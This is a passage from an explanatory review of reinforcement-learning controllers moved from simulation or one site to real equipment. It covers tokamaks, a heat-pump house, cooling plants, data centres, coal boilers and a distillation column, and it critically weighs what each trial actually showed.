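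Even on DIII-D, a policy can't always be reused from one discharge to the next, because each policy works with only one arrangement of the patch panel. The panel determines which coils are active and which way their current flows, and operators may rewire it to produce another plasma shape. According to the paper, the training procedure should carry over to other tokamaks if a simulator is available, but that would transfer the training method rather than a trained policy, and the paper reports no test of it.

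### One policy on four reconstructed discharges

Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, moved a policy between simulated discharges before trying it on the machine. EXL-50U is a compact tokamak owned by the Chinese company ENN. Its plasma is taller than it is wide, which improves confinement but makes the vertical position unstable, so a small displacement grows exponentially unless a coil pushes the plasma back. In a series of 251 discharges, 38% ended in a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma. Vertical displacement caused 77% of these disruptions.

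The policy's only input is the plasma's vertical position, and its only output is the voltage of one coil. Xing and colleagues trained it on a reconstruction of discharge 17567, a model whose coefficients change every 10 milliseconds to follow the measured plasma. They then ran it, without retuning, on a reconstruction of discharge 16235. The policy had to raise the plasma by 50 mm, hold it there and bring it back within a quarter of a second, using noisy and slightly delayed measurements.

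They compared the policy with a PID controller and with a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), which calculates its feedback gains from a simplified model of the plant. They also tested versions of the policy and the LQR with an added integral term. All the results in this table come from simulation:

| Controller | Settling time | Tracking error (10⁻⁵ m·s²) | Average coil voltage (root mean square) |
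|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 77 ms | 6.67 | 35.7 V |
| LQR | never settled | 96.07 | 37.7 V |
| LQR with integral term | 79 ms | 9.20 | 36.8 V |
| Policy | 10 ms | 14.14 | 24.4 V |
| Policy with integral term | 19 ms | 3.06 | 30.3 V |

The tracking error is the sum of the sizes of the deviations, each multiplied by the time since the start, so a lasting offset counts heavily. The policy without the integral term had about twice the error of the ordinary PID controller, although it used less voltage. With the integral term, the policy had less than half the PID controller's error.

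The controllers rank differently by settling time, which is the first moment, from 10 milliseconds onwards, at which the error stays within 5 mm for 20 milliseconds. A controller can meet this condition early and drift away later. The policy without the integral term had the shortest settling time that the definition allows, but more than twice the PID controller's tracking error.

Xing and colleagues then ran the policy with the integral term on four reconstructions, again without retuning. It settled in 10 to 19 milliseconds on each, with tracking errors between 2.01 and 3.06. One of the four was the training discharge, where the error was 2.93, so tracking was not obviously worse on the other three. But all four reconstructions describe the same tokamak and come from the same modelling method, so anything that method leaves out is missing from all of them.

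### Why an integral term removes a steady error

The heated tank shows how the integral term helps. Suppose that the tank is at 20 °C with the steam valve closed. With the source plant's process gain of 1, holding 70 °C takes an opening of 50%. A policy that responds only to the present temperature might learn the rule

opening = 50 + 5 × (70 − temperature).

On a target plant with a process gain of 0.8, an opening of 50% heats the tank only to 60 °C, and holding 70 °C takes 62.5%. The rule opens the valve beyond 50% only while the tank is too cold, so the tank settles at 68 °C, 2 °C too cold. At that temperature the error adds 10 points to the opening, and the resulting 60% holds the tank at 20 + 0.8 × 60 = 68 °C.

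A rule four times as steep would reduce the error to 0.6 °C, but with the tank's one-minute dead time it would also bring the loop to the edge of instability.

With an integral term, the total of past errors is still growing at 68 °C, so the valve keeps opening. The total stops changing only when the error is zero, so the temperature can settle only at 70 °C. The controller brings the valve to 62.5% without any information about the new gain.

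This works only if the loop remains stable despite the lag that the integral term adds. The valve must also be able to reach the opening the plant needs. With a process gain of 0.4, the tank would need an opening of 125%, so the valve would stay fully open while the total kept growing. Unless the controller limits the total, the tank would overheat once conditions allowed it to reach 70 °C.

Conventional controllers can also have steady-state errors. In the simulated test on EXL-50U, the integral term cut the LQR's tracking error by a factor of ten. Learned policies often lack an integral term. *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control* (2023), by Google DeepMind and the Swiss Plasma Center, aims to reduce steady-state error, one of the drawbacks of RL compared with traditional feedback control. The researchers changed the policy's design and training, and tested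 the result on the TCV tokamak in Lausanne. For process plants, the PID layer that Bloor and colleagues built into their reactor policy already provides integral action.

### The policy on the real EXL-50U

The policy then controlled the real plasma in more than ten discharges without retuning, and kept it stable whenever it was in control. This policy is labelled in the paper as the version without the integral term, so the published device tests don't confirm the large improvement that the term gave in simulation.

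Xing and colleagues compared the policy with the tokamak's usual PID controller in seven discharges. In each, the PID controller ran for 100 milliseconds and the policy ran for the next 100. Both typically kept the average error between 1 and 5 mm, and the policy used less voltage in all seven. Because the PID controller always ran first, a change in the plasma between the two periods could explain part of the difference. The target position was also constant, whereas it moved by 50 mm in the simulated test.

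In one discharge, the policy kept controlling the plasma for another 100 milliseconds while the plasma current fell towards the end of the run. The policy had worked well just before this, and the machine and its wiring had not changed, but the plasma drifted away from the target and its oscillations grew. The researchers attribute this to a mismatch between model and plant, and expect the fix to require a more robust design or a model that adapts during operation.

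### A heat pump in an occupied house

Fusion experiments last seconds, with specialists watching. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control*, Manjavacas, Suárez-Caro and colleagues (2026) describe a longer trial in an occupied house in Madrid. They trained a policy on an EnergyPlus model of the house, then used it to control the real heating from 24 March to 5 April 2026. Every half hour, the policy set the temperature of the water from the heat pump and opened or closed the valve of each underfloor heating circuit. During training, they varied the weather and the occupants' temperature settings at random but kept the building the same.

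The researchers did not fine-tune the policy in the house, but they had to revise the simulator and retrain the policy before it could run properly. The house had no sensors for two of the policy's original inputs, diffuse sunlight and the temperature of the water returning to the heat pump. Outdoor humidity and sunlight also differed from the weather file. Indoor humidity jumped when someone showered and left the bathroom door open, so the researchers added this effect to the simulator.

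The showers mattered because relative humidity was one of the strongest influences on the policy's actions, along with indoor temperature and the time. Humidity has little to do with how much heat a floor should supply, so the policy had probably learned a correlation that held only in the simulated data. The team found the discrepancy by comparing the simulation with measurements from the house, and a supplier would have to repeat that comparison in the next house.

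During the trial, temperatures mostly stayed within the comfort range, and the largest departures from it were brief and below 1 °C. Sunshine caused much of the overheating by continuing to warm rooms whose valves were closed. The trial took place in mild weather and had no conventional controller for comparison, so it doesn't show whether the policy saved energy or how it would perform in a cold January.

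Some practical problems were outside the thermal model. The relays that operated the valves communicated by Wi-Fi from inside a metal enclosure and sometimes lost their connection. A valve could then stay in the wrong position until the next decision half an hour later. The valves also took one or two minutes to move, while the simulated ones moved instantly. That delay hardly matters with half-hourly decisions, but in a faster loop it could greatly reduce the stability margin.

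A separate test by Manjavacas and colleagues is closer to a move between buildings, but was run only in simulation. They trained a policy on a generic house in Stockholm's climate and ran it in versions of the house with leakier walls, different windows or more conductive materials. Average deviations from the comfort range were about 0.1 °C in most versions and about 0.5 °C in the worst. Energy use rose in all of them. A leakier house needs more heat under any controller, and the paper doesn't include a policy trained on the altered houses, so how much the transfer itself worsened performance is unknown.

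### Tanks, waste heat and hydraulics

Studies of process equipment do not always make clear whether a test used real hardware. In *Surrogate Empowered Sim2Real Transfer of Deep Reinforcement Learning for ORC Superheat Control*, Lin, Luo and colleagues (2023) study a unit that generates electricity from waste heat by boiling an organic fluid. Their policy adjusts a pump to control how far the vapour's temperature is above the boiling point. They trained it first on a neural network fitted to 10,000 operating records, and then on what they call the actual system. That system was probably a second simulator, because they describe it only through equations and report training another policy on it from scratch for thousands of episodes, although they call such training impractical on physical equipment.

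The results still show the benefit of fine-tuning a pre-trained policy, which reached a high reward within a few episodes, while a policy trained from scratch needed thousands. The outcome also depended on how much the policy varied its actions to explore. Of the four variances tested, the largest (0.35) gave the worst result, and the smallest (0.05) led to slow improvement and a lower final reward than the two in between. Finding a good variance by trial and error would be risky on a real plant.

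There is a similar gap in the work on laboratory water tanks, where neither of two experiments ran a transferred policy on real tanks. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024) describes an experiment in which RL tuned a PI controller on a real two-tank rig, but the algorithm learned from that rig's own data. McClement and colleagues did move a pre-trained tuner to an unfamiliar process, but that process was a simulation of the same rig.

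A second simulator can reveal problems before a policy reaches the hardware. *Data-driven control of hydraulic impact hammers under strict operational and control constraints* (2026) describes policies for a small excavator with a hydraulic hammer. Before using them on the machine, the researchers ran them in another simulator with delays that occur on the real excavator but were missing from training. The policies succeeded noticeably less often when the task demanded high precision. The success rate of a controller that planned its actions during operation did not drop this way. The researchers attribute the difference partly to the delays and partly to the different reward functions of the two kinds of controller.

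*Contraction Metric Based Safe Reinforcement Learning Force Control for a Hydraulic Actuator* (2026) compares a policy trained on the target machine, a real hydraulic actuator, with one trained only in simulation, on a model of that actuator. Both policies adjusted the gains of a PI controller while it tracked four force signals. A third controller kept its gains fixed at the highest values the policies could choose.

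On a signal of 0.5 cycles per second, the two policies had similar errors of 5.5 and 5.3 newtons, and the fixed gains had a lower error of 3.3 newtons. On the other three signals, the policy trained on the actuator had the lowest error, 12 to 14% below that of the policy trained in simulation. The policy trained in simulation was worse than the fixed gains on three of the four signals and level with them on the fourth, so the fixed gains would have been the better choice without training on the actuator itself.

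## A measured field trial at two building cooling plants

A controller can also learn only from the plant it runs, without a simulator. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial of this approach at two working cooling plants. DeepMind and Google ran the trial with Trane Technologies, a supplier of building management systems. One plant serves several buildings on a university campus, and the other serves a commercial building with a shopping centre, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. The learned controller used about 9% less energy than the existing controls at one site and 13% less at the other.

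Each plant chills water and pumps it through the buildings. Chillers move heat from this water into a second water loop, and cooling towers release the heat outdoors by evaporation. Supervisory control normally follows a set of fixed rules called the Sequence of Operations. The learned controller, BCOOLER, took over from these rules and left the local control loops in place.

BCOOLER adapts a method that Google had used in its data centres. According to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems* (2024), Google's system collects readings from thousands of sensors every five minutes, predicts the effects of different cooling actions, and chooses those that use the least energy within safety limits. Google's often-quoted saving of 40% of cooling energy is weaker evidence than the trial. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) notes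 that the claim was criticised for lacking peer review and reproducibility. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) does not count the Google system as confirmed reinforcement learning, because no public primary source rules out ordinary predictive control.

Moving to commercial buildings made the problem harder. Cooling demand in a Google data centre is fairly steady, but in a commercial building it changes with the number of people inside. BCOOLER also had to run several chillers, which added many possible actions and many limits.

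### How the controller chose its settings

BCOOLER's networks predict what each possible action would do, and a search then picks an action. No network outputs actions directly, so the policy consists of the networks, the search and the list of limits.

Every five minutes, BCOOLER reads 50 measurements and chooses 12 settings, such as water temperatures, flow rates and the number of pumps to run. Ten networks each use the measurements and a set of candidate settings to predict the plant's average power over the next 15 minutes. They also predict the highest or lowest value that each of 24 measurements that must stay within limits will reach in that time. The networks have the same design but started from different random weights and received the training data in different orders, so the spread of their predictions gives a rough measure of uncertainty.

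The search starts with up to 100,000 candidate actions that respect all the fixed limits on the settings themselves. For each limited measurement, let μ be the average of the ten predictions, σ their standard deviation and u the upper limit. BCOOLER keeps a candidate only if

μ + σ ≤ u.

Suppose the supply water must stay at or below 45 °F (7.2 °C), and the average prediction for a candidate is 44.6 °F. If σ is 0.3 °F, the sum is 44.9 °F and the candidate passes. If σ is 0.6 °F, the sum is 45.2 °F and BCOOLER discards the candidate.

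From the remaining candidates, BCOOLER usually takes the action with the lowest predicted power plus one standard deviation, which favours actions for which the networks make similar predictions. In 5% of decisions it explores instead. For these, it subtracts the standard deviation, so that promising but uncertain actions score better, and picks one at random with a preference for good scores. The networks retrain every day on data that includes the newest records, so the results of this exploration soon influence BCOOLER's decisions.

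The old rules remained available throughout. BCOOLER could control the plant only after an operator flipped a switch. If BCOOLER broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or found no permitted action, the plant automatically returned to the old rules. DeepMind's team and Trane could also turn BCOOLER off by hand. In either case, Trane had to flip the switch again before BCOOLER could resume.

### How the trial measured the savings

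Energy use depends so much on the weather that comparing one month with the next would be a poor test of a controller. The team therefore alternated BCOOLER and the old rules day by day, for three months at each site. Because a week has an odd number of days, each controller ran on every day of the week once a fortnight. The team excluded the two hours after each changeover from the analysis so that the effects of one controller would not count towards the other's results.

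They also sorted the remaining hours into groups with similar outdoor temperature and cooling load, and compared the controllers only within each group. The overall saving is a weighted average:

saving = Σ (share of time in group) × (saving within group).

If BCOOLER happened to get more of the cool days, this calculation would stop the cool weather from counting as a saving.

Luo and colleagues do not say which result came from which site. Rawat assigns 9% to the university and 13% to the commercial building, based only on the order in which the paper introduces them. BCOOLER kept measurements within their limits most of the time, about as often as the old rules did.

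The old rules were a stronger baseline than usual because engineers had tuned them while preparing the sites for the trial, so an average plant might save more. The tests ran between warmer and cooler seasons, and BCOOLER saved least when the weather was hot and the load high. Luo and colleagues suggest that machines running near full capacity leave the controller fewer choices. A plant in a hot climate would spend more of the year in that condition, so it might save less.

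BCOOLER's savings grew during the trial. More data may have improved the networks, but the team also fixed software, and autumn weather may have allowed larger savings. The final percentages therefore average the results of a controller that kept changing. Each site had only about 45 days of learned control, far too few to measure how often a rare dangerous failure would occur.

According to the records, some of the savings came from changing the temperature of the water between the cooling towers and the chillers. The old rules held it at a fixed setpoint, while BCOOLER often chose a lower one. The towers then used more electricity, but the chillers' use fell by more. The best setpoint depends on the weather, the load and which machines are running, so one that saves energy at one plant could waste it at another.

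### Limits that nobody had written down

The operators of the two plants could usually recognise an unacceptable situation, but they had never needed to list every such situation in advance. BCOOLER needed that list as inequalities. After many discussions with Trane and the facility managers, the team arrived at 59 limits on actions and 24 on measurements. (The paper gives each count once, not separately for the two sites.)

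Some limits are simple, such as a maximum for a chiller's temperature setpoint. One of the more complicated ones had this form:

t₁ ≤ min( h₃, 3 + max( h₁, min( l₁, l₁ + (o₁ − l₂)·(h₁ − l₁)/(h₂ − l₂) ) ) ).

Here t₁ is a measured temperature, and the other symbols are either measurements or values chosen by the facility manager. If h₁ is lower than l₁ and h₂ is higher than l₂, the permitted temperature starts at l₁ + 3, falls linearly to h₁ + 3 as o₁ rises from l₂ to h₂, and then stays there. The permitted temperature never exceeds h₃. A manager might want such a rule to get colder water in hotter weather. The formula could be used at a second plant, but its values would need checking there. Luo and colleagues note that these values may change over time even at one plant.

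In some five-minute steps, the limits in the first version of the list contradicted each other and left no permitted action. The team had to find the conflicting limits and work out with Trane which were necessary. They found other faults by comparing BCOOLER's decisions with those of the old rules. Several times the old rules had taken an action that BCOOLER would have chosen if its limits had allowed it, so the team relaxed those limits.

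Both checks find limits that are too tight. If a limit were missing or too loose, BCOOLER would still have actions to choose from, and the problem might show up only when the plant reached a bad state. An owner who copies the list from another site should therefore worry more about missing limits, since an optimiser will take any permitted action that improves its objective.

### Measurements and chillers

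The team selected 50 of the 176 measurements in the plant data, using their knowledge of cooling plants and a calculation of how strongly each input influenced the predictions. They also gave different groups of predictions different inputs. A prediction of water flow may need only the flow setpoint and a few readings near the pump, whereas total energy depends on almost every action.

The team wrote rules to set the number of running chillers, based on expert knowledge and the plant's past data, instead of leaving this decision to the networks. To limit wear, a chiller could not switch on or off more than once every two hours. Before stopping one, a controller must therefore predict whether the others can carry the load for the next two hours, but BCOOLER's networks predict only 15 minutes ahead. BCOOLER applied the rules first, then used the networks to choose the remaining settings.

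The networks also did not control the order in which chillers started. Operators change that order only every few weeks and have to balance running time across the machines over a similar period, so learning to set it would have required predicting weeks ahead.

The number of combinations the controller must search depends on the plant's equipment. The site whose actions the paper lists has three chillers, seven continuous settings and five whole-number choices. With four values for each continuous setting, that makes about 7 million combinations before any limits apply. A fourth chiller would add another temperature setting and one more option to each of two whole-number choices, raising the total to about 44 million. BCOOLER has less than a minute to decide, so the team had to discard forbidden combinations while generating them instead of checking each one afterwards.

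### Predictions that did not depend on the actions

Early versions of the networks predicted energy use well but were useless for choosing actions. When the team changed only an action in the input, the prediction often stayed the same, because the networks had learned to predict from the weather, the load and other measurements alone.

This was because the training records were collected under the old rules, which had kept many settings constant. The records therefore had the same gap as those of the two pumps that always ran at the same speed.

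Ordinary tests can miss this, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose that a second pump adds 10 kW and that the old rules ran it in 1% of the records. Ignoring the pump adds about 1 kW² to the mean squared error of the power predictions. If other influences already cause errors of 20 kW, the mean squared error is about 400 kW², so ignoring the pump raises it by only 0.25%. But when BCOOLER compares two candidate actions, the weather and the load are the same for both. The 10 kW is then the entire difference in power between them, and a network that ignores the pump can't predict which one uses less.

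The spread between the ten networks' predictions is poor protection against this failure. If all ten networks leave out the effect of the same pump, their predictions are similar, and BCOOLER treats them as reliable.

#### Testing sensitivity instead of accuracy

The team used sensitivity tests to look for the problem. First they worked out how the plant should respond to a change, using expert knowledge and carefully selected records. For example, they compared hours with similar outdoor conditions and found that two chillers used more power than one at a cooling load of about 200 tons (700 kW of heat), but less than one at 800 tons. Then they took a record with two chillers running, changed the input to one chiller running, and checked whether the predicted power moved in the right direction and by the right amount. In another test, they raised and lowered the chillers' temperature setpoint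 by half a degree from 42 °F.

The team eventually had a few dozen expected relationships and a large set of automatically generated tests. They combined the results into one score:

score = average of |predicted change − expected change| / typical size of the change.

The score is averaged over the recorded situations for each relationship and then over all relationships, and a lower score is better. For energy, the researchers chose the divisor by hand because most of the recorded variation came from the weather. This score became the main criterion for deciding whether to put a new model into operation.

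Giving each prediction fewer, carefully chosen inputs improved the score, though it sometimes increased the ordinary prediction error, which the team accepted. Even then, the networks did not learn how the number of condenser water pumps affected total energy, although these pumps use a lot of power. The team solved this by training only on records from BCOOLER's own operation, which contained deliberate variation. They discarded the records from operation under the old rules, although there were about ten times as many of them.

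At a new site, years of stored data may therefore be less useful than a few weeks of varied operation. But BCOOLER collected only about 300 records a day, and the facility managers expected it to perform as well as the old rules within a few weeks.

Sensitivity tests would also be an easy way to check a model brought from another plant before it controlled anything. Engineers would need to work out new expected responses for the target plant, because the load above which running a second chiller saves power depends on the chillers. Each test changes only one action at a time, so a model could pass them all and still be wrong about the effect of changing two actions together.

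### Sensors that drift

The chillers at these plants feed a common pipe. When only one chiller is running, the thermometer at its outlet and the one in the common pipe should read almost the same. But their readings drifted apart and jumped when a technician recalibrated the chiller's thermometer.

BCOOLER learned to allow for such differences. In one case, the supply water had to measure 45 °F or colder in the common pipe, but the chiller's thermometer read 2 °F higher than the pipe's. Setting the chiller to 45 °F therefore gave a pipe reading of 43 °F, which was colder than necessary. BCOOLER set the chiller to 47 °F instead, which brought the pipe reading to 45 °F.

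Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, and it did save energy while keeping the measured temperature within the limit. At another site, it could push the water above the limit, though this is an inference that nobody has tested. If the two thermometers there agree, a setpoint of 47 °F gives water at 47 °F, which is 2 °F too warm. Recalibration at the original site would have the same effect until BCOOLER learned the new relationship. Daily retraining helps, but after a month or two each new day is a small part of the training data, so BCOOLER may adjust slowly.

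The correction also assumes that the thermometer in the pipe is the accurate one. BCOOLER has no independent evidence of this and adjusts to that thermometer because the limit applies to its reading. If the chiller's thermometer were right instead, the water would be at 47 °F even though the pipe thermometer's reading looked correct.

The plants changed in other ways too. Cleaning a fouled chiller restores its efficiency at once, and the software that passes BCOOLER's settings to the equipment changed several times during the trial. A network that stays fixed after a move cannot adapt to such changes the way one retrained at the plant can.

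### What carried over to the second site

The clearest benefit at the second site came from a checklist of data faults the team had found at the first: missing data, physically impossible readings, sudden jumps, sensors stuck at one value, and sensors whose units differed from those used in the limits. The checklist made checking the second site's data much faster, though the paper doesn't report how many hours it saved.

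The algorithm also carried over, beating tuned conventional rules at two plants with different buildings and uses. This is good evidence for method transfer, but the trial did not test policy transfer because the team did not run the networks from one plant at the other.

The trial also can't show which parts of the method mattered. Testing one part would have meant running two versions side by side long enough to cover a range of weather, and the team did not have time. It is therefore unclear how much of the saving, if any, came from the networks. People wrote the new rules for how many chillers to run, and those rules may have been better than the old ones. If so, an owner could get part of the 9% or 13% saving by improving the conventional controls.

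Luo and colleagues conclude that no off-the-shelf RL algorithm would have worked without significant changes. They say the method must need far less engineering at each building if it is to reach many more of them. They propose simulating varied plants as one way to carry knowledge from one plant to another.

DeepMind published such a simulator in the same year. In *Semi-analytical Industrial Cooling System Model for Reinforcement Learning*, Chervonyi, Dutta and colleagues (2022) warn that a policy trained at one facility may fail to generalise to another because its inputs differ slightly. They list this as one difficulty of working with live plants but do not measure it. Their simulator combines equations for chillers, towers and pumps with commercial software for water flow. The chiller equation has four constants, which must be tuned to a real chiller's measurements to match it precisely.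 A model built this way still needs data from each plant, although probably much less than a policy learned from scratch.

### Offline RL in a production data centre

The trial's team discarded the old controller's records, whereas Zhan, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained only on such records in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They ran their policies in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China during 2024. Each room has 10 or 11 air-cooling units, which blow air over pipes of cold water. Every five minutes, the policy sets each unit's fan speed and water valve, which separate PID controllers normally control.

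The records had the same weakness as those in the DeepMind trial, because some fans ran at nearly constant speed for long periods under PID control. Zhan and colleagues therefore restricted what the model could learn. They connected each sensor in the model only to nearby sensors and cooling units. They also trained one part of the model to predict forwards in time and another backwards, and penalised disagreement between the two. They then penalised the policy for moving far from recorded actions and for choosing actions on which the two parts disagreed.

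The operator allowed the policy to control four units per room at first, then six, and finally all of them. The table gives the cooling units' energy use as a percentage of the servers' energy use:

| Room | PID | Policy on 4 units | Policy on 6 units | Policy on all units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.3–4.4% | 3.6–3.7% | 3.6% | 3.4% |
| B | 6.0% | 5.2% | 5.1% | 4.9% |

These are reductions of 14 to 21%. In more than 2,000 hours of operation, the researchers observed no breach of the temperature limits.

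The percentages cover only the units inside the rooms. When it controlled all units, the policy saved about 5 kW in room A and 7 kW in room B, or roughly 1% of the servers' power. It saved fan energy partly by opening the water valves further, which could shift some of the load to the chillers and pumps outside the room. Zhan and colleagues found no noticeable change in the temperature of the incoming water or the speed of the chilled-water pumps when the policy took over. They don't report the chillers' electricity use.

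The comparison is also weaker than one that alternates the controllers by day. The PID figures in the table come from two days in May, while the policy controlled all units in October and November, for about one day in room A and just over two in room B. Zhan and colleagues chose periods with similar server loads and also report that energy use dropped directly after the policy took over. In a longer test in room B, the policy controlled four units for 14 days, and PID control ran for the next 14. Energy use was lower under the policy at every level of server load. Four of the paper's authors work for Global Data Solutions, which helped fund the research.

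On a small test rig with 22 servers, the researchers could risk trying methods that might overheat the equipment. One was Conservative Q-Learning, the standard remedy for overoptimistic estimates in offline RL. It saved energy but let the air in front of the servers get hotter than the limit, so its caution about unfamiliar actions was evidently not enough to keep the temperature safe there.

Zhan and colleagues describe their system as transferable to data centres with other layouts, and propose retraining it every few months. This claim, too, is about the method rather than a trained network. Rooms A and B are in the same data centre and do the same job, but room A's data had 108 measurements and actions and room B's had 101, so an ordinary network trained for one room would be the wrong size for the other.

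### Other data centres up to 2026

Since the trial, companies have announced wider use but given much less detail. Meta has used an RL policy to set the airflow in one data-centre region since 2021. In *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024), Meta reports average savings there of 20% of supply-fan energy and 4% of water, and says it is extending the approach to its other existing sites. Meta trains the policy in a physics-based simulation that includes the building's geometry, materials and equipment, and expects this to allow rapid deployment in new data centres that have no operating records. The post gives no results from such a site, so it remains unclear how accurate a simulation is when it has not been compared with the finished building.

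The Canadian telecommunications company TELUS and the Vector Institute, a research centre, have built a system for TELUS buildings that also starts from a model of each site. According to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, the preparation included collecting energy data, interviewing facility managers and calibrating a building model against measured consumption. The DeepMind team got its list of limits from discussions similar to these interviews.

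Phaidra (2026), whose chief executive formerly led DeepMind's energy team, announced an RL controller for liquid-cooled AI servers in March. When thousands of processors start work at once, the coolant temperature takes several minutes to reflect the extra heat. The controller reads the servers' electrical power and increases cooling before the coolant warms up. Phaidra reports that temperature overshoots were 75 to 80% smaller than with well-tuned PID control, and that the cloud company CoreWeave is extending the system across its liquid-cooled data centres. But the PID controllers reacted only to coolant temperature, so some of the improvement may come from the power measurement, which a conventional controller could also use. Phaidra also doesn't say in the announcement whether it trains the controller separately for each site.

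Equinix (2026), which runs data centres for other companies, writes in *The Sustainability Stack* that "adaptive AI controls" save 900 MWh a year at a site in Frankfurt. The company doesn't say whether these controls use RL, and it was still evaluating a wider roll-out in May 2026. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review published in September, finds that algorithms have advanced faster than the evidence from deployments. None of these companies has published a test in which a policy trained at one site ran unchanged at another.

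## Reports from power stations, chemical plants and gas plants

Learned controllers also run coal-fired boilers, distillation columns and gas-treatment units, or advise the people who run them. Most information about these installations comes from the companies that built or bought them, and few of those companies measured the effect as carefully as it was measured in the cooling trial. For each installation, it matters what was moved from one site to the next, who reports the results, and what they compared.

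### DeepThermal at four coal-fired power stations

*DeepThermal* (2021) describes a system that Zhan, Xu and colleagues developed at the Chinese company JD Technology and installed at four coal-fired power stations. Zhan later led the offline RL study in the Chinese data centre. This is early evidence, since the tests with stated dates took place in July 2020 and the final version of the paper appeared in 2022.

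In these stations, mills grind coal to powder and fans blow it into a furnace, where extra air enters at 20 to 48 points. The burning coal turns water into steam, which drives a turbine. Too little air leaves some of the coal unburnt, while too much carries heat up the chimney. The best balance depends on 70 to 100 main control settings and on the chemistry of the coal. DeepThermal's reward gives 80% of the weight to combustion efficiency and 20% to lower emissions of nitrogen oxides. It also includes penalties for missing the required power output or breaking limits on pressure and temperature.

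#### A simulator learned from the station's records

The researchers thought it impossible to build an accurate physical simulator of such a boiler, so they trained a neural network on one to two years of operating records to imitate it. They left out older records because the equipment had since changed or worn. The network has three parts, for grinding, burning and steam, and each passes information to the next. This structure helps make up for missing measurements, since some parts of a boiler are too hot for sensors.

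In the published accuracy figures, the root-mean-square error is smaller than the mean absolute error for four of the five prediction methods compared, which is mathematically impossible. The researchers probably forgot to take the square root. If so, the new network's root-mean-square error was about 38% lower than that of the best standard method, instead of 61% lower as the figures suggest.

A policy also adapts to its simulator's mistakes, so DeepThermal starts each simulated run from a real record and checks every simulated step in two ways.

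The first check measures how sensitive the simulator's prediction is to its inputs. The algorithm adds small random changes to the readings and actions, repeats the prediction several times, and calculates the variance of the results. If these changes move a predicted gas temperature from 130 °C to anywhere between 120 and 140 °C, the simulator is unreliable at that point, and the algorithm discards the step.

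The second check estimates how common that combination of readings and actions is in the station's records. If the estimate p is at or above a threshold l, the step keeps its full reward r. If p is lower, the step stays in the training data with a smaller reward:

reduced reward = r / (1 + κ·(l − p)).

The constant κ sets how strict the penalty is. With κ = 5, which the researchers used in tests on simulated robots, a step that falls short of the threshold by 0.2 loses half its reward. The policy can still learn to take unusual actions, but only if the expected improvement is large.

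Both thresholds are percentiles of values calculated from the station's own records, so they adjust automatically to a new station. In the robot tests, a tolerant threshold worked better where the simulator was accurate, and a strict one worked better where it was poor. Engineers at a new station would therefore still have to choose the percentiles, without knowing how accurate their simulator was.

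The sensitivity check also fails to detect a simulator that does not respond to a control action, because its predictions stay steady whatever the action is. The early networks in the cooling trial had this fault. The second check offers some protection, since an action that rarely occurs in the records has a low p.

#### What moved between the stations

The four stations had different sensors and controls. After Zhan, Xu and colleagues merged sensors that measured similar things, there were still about 100 to 170 inputs and 30 to 50 actions, depending on the station, so a network from one station would rarely fit another. They used the same learning algorithm and supporting software at all four stations but redesigned the screens to match each station's existing control system. This is method transfer. They describe no test of one station's policy at another. Even at a single station, they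 expect to retrain or fine-tune the policy every few months as the equipment ages.

They also merged controls that normally operate together into single actions. This makes learning easier, but the network can't learn each control's separate effect, just as it couldn't for the pumps that always ran at the same speed. At a station that operates these controls separately, someone would have to redefine the actions.

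#### Six short tests

DeepThermal doesn't move any valves. Its screen shows the present and recommended value of each setting, and operators make the changes. The researchers report experiments at all four stations but give figures for only two, Nanning and Langfang:

| Station | Power output | Length of test | Largest gain in efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nanning | 270 MW | 1–1.5 hours | 0.52 points |
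| Nanning | 290 MW | 1–1.5 hours | 0.31 points |
| Nanning | 310 MW | 1–1.5 hours | 0.48 points |
| Langfang | 200 MW | 79 minutes | 0.65 points |
| Langfang | 250 MW | 63 minutes | 0.56 points |
| Langfang | 300 MW | 125 minutes | 0.51 points |

The gains are in percentage points. In the best test, efficiency rose from 93.34% to 93.99%. The researchers estimate that an improvement of half a point at a 600 MW unit saves more than 4,000 tons of coal a year.

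However, each figure compares the starting value with the highest value reached afterwards, and efficiency readings fluctuate. If they vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the highest of ten independent readings in a test will exceed the starting value by about 0.3 points on average, even when the advice has no effect. The paper doesn't state how much efficiency varied in normal operation, so the share of the gain that chance could explain is unknown.

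Other readings suggest that at least part of the improvement was real. In the 200 MW test, the exhaust gas temperature fell from 136.7 to 128.1 °C, and in the 300 MW test, the unburnt carbon in the ash fell from 0.56% to 0.38%. Both changes mean that less heat or fuel was wasted. But engineers usually calculate boiler efficiency from readings like these, so the readings are not fully independent evidence of the improvement.

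The tests had no control group, so the improvements may have come from operators paying more attention to combustion for an hour, and an expert without the software might have found the same ones. An hour is also too short to detect slow effects. At Nanning, the oxygen in the exhaust gas fell in all three tests, which means the furnace was running with less spare air. This saves heat, but over months too little air can increase deposits and corrosion on the boiler's tubes.

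### Yokogawa's controllers in Japan and Saudi Arabia

Yokogawa, a Japanese supplier of control systems, lets its learned policies operate equipment directly. It trains them with Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), a reinforcement learning algorithm it developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology.

An early trial took place in Yokkaichi, Japan, at a plant that now belongs to the rubber manufacturer ENEOS Materials. *L'IA de conduite de Yokogawa devient une fonction standard de CENTUM* (2026), an article on the French news site Le Fil IA, reports that for 35 days in January and February 2022, a learned policy controlled two valves on a column that distils butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. It also reports that holding the liquid level took 40% less steam than under manual control, and that the companies announced the policy's permanent adoption in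 March 2023. AI agents write the site's articles, which appear without human review, so these details need checking against the companies' own records.

The 40% steam saving is relative to manual control. Operators who adjust a valve by hand can't correct it every few seconds, so they tend to keep a margin, which uses extra steam. Any automatic controller that worked on this column might therefore have saved part of the 40%. The figure may also cover only part of the plant's steam use. The 35 days were in winter, so they don't show how the policy would perform with summer cooling water.

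#### The Fadhili gas plant

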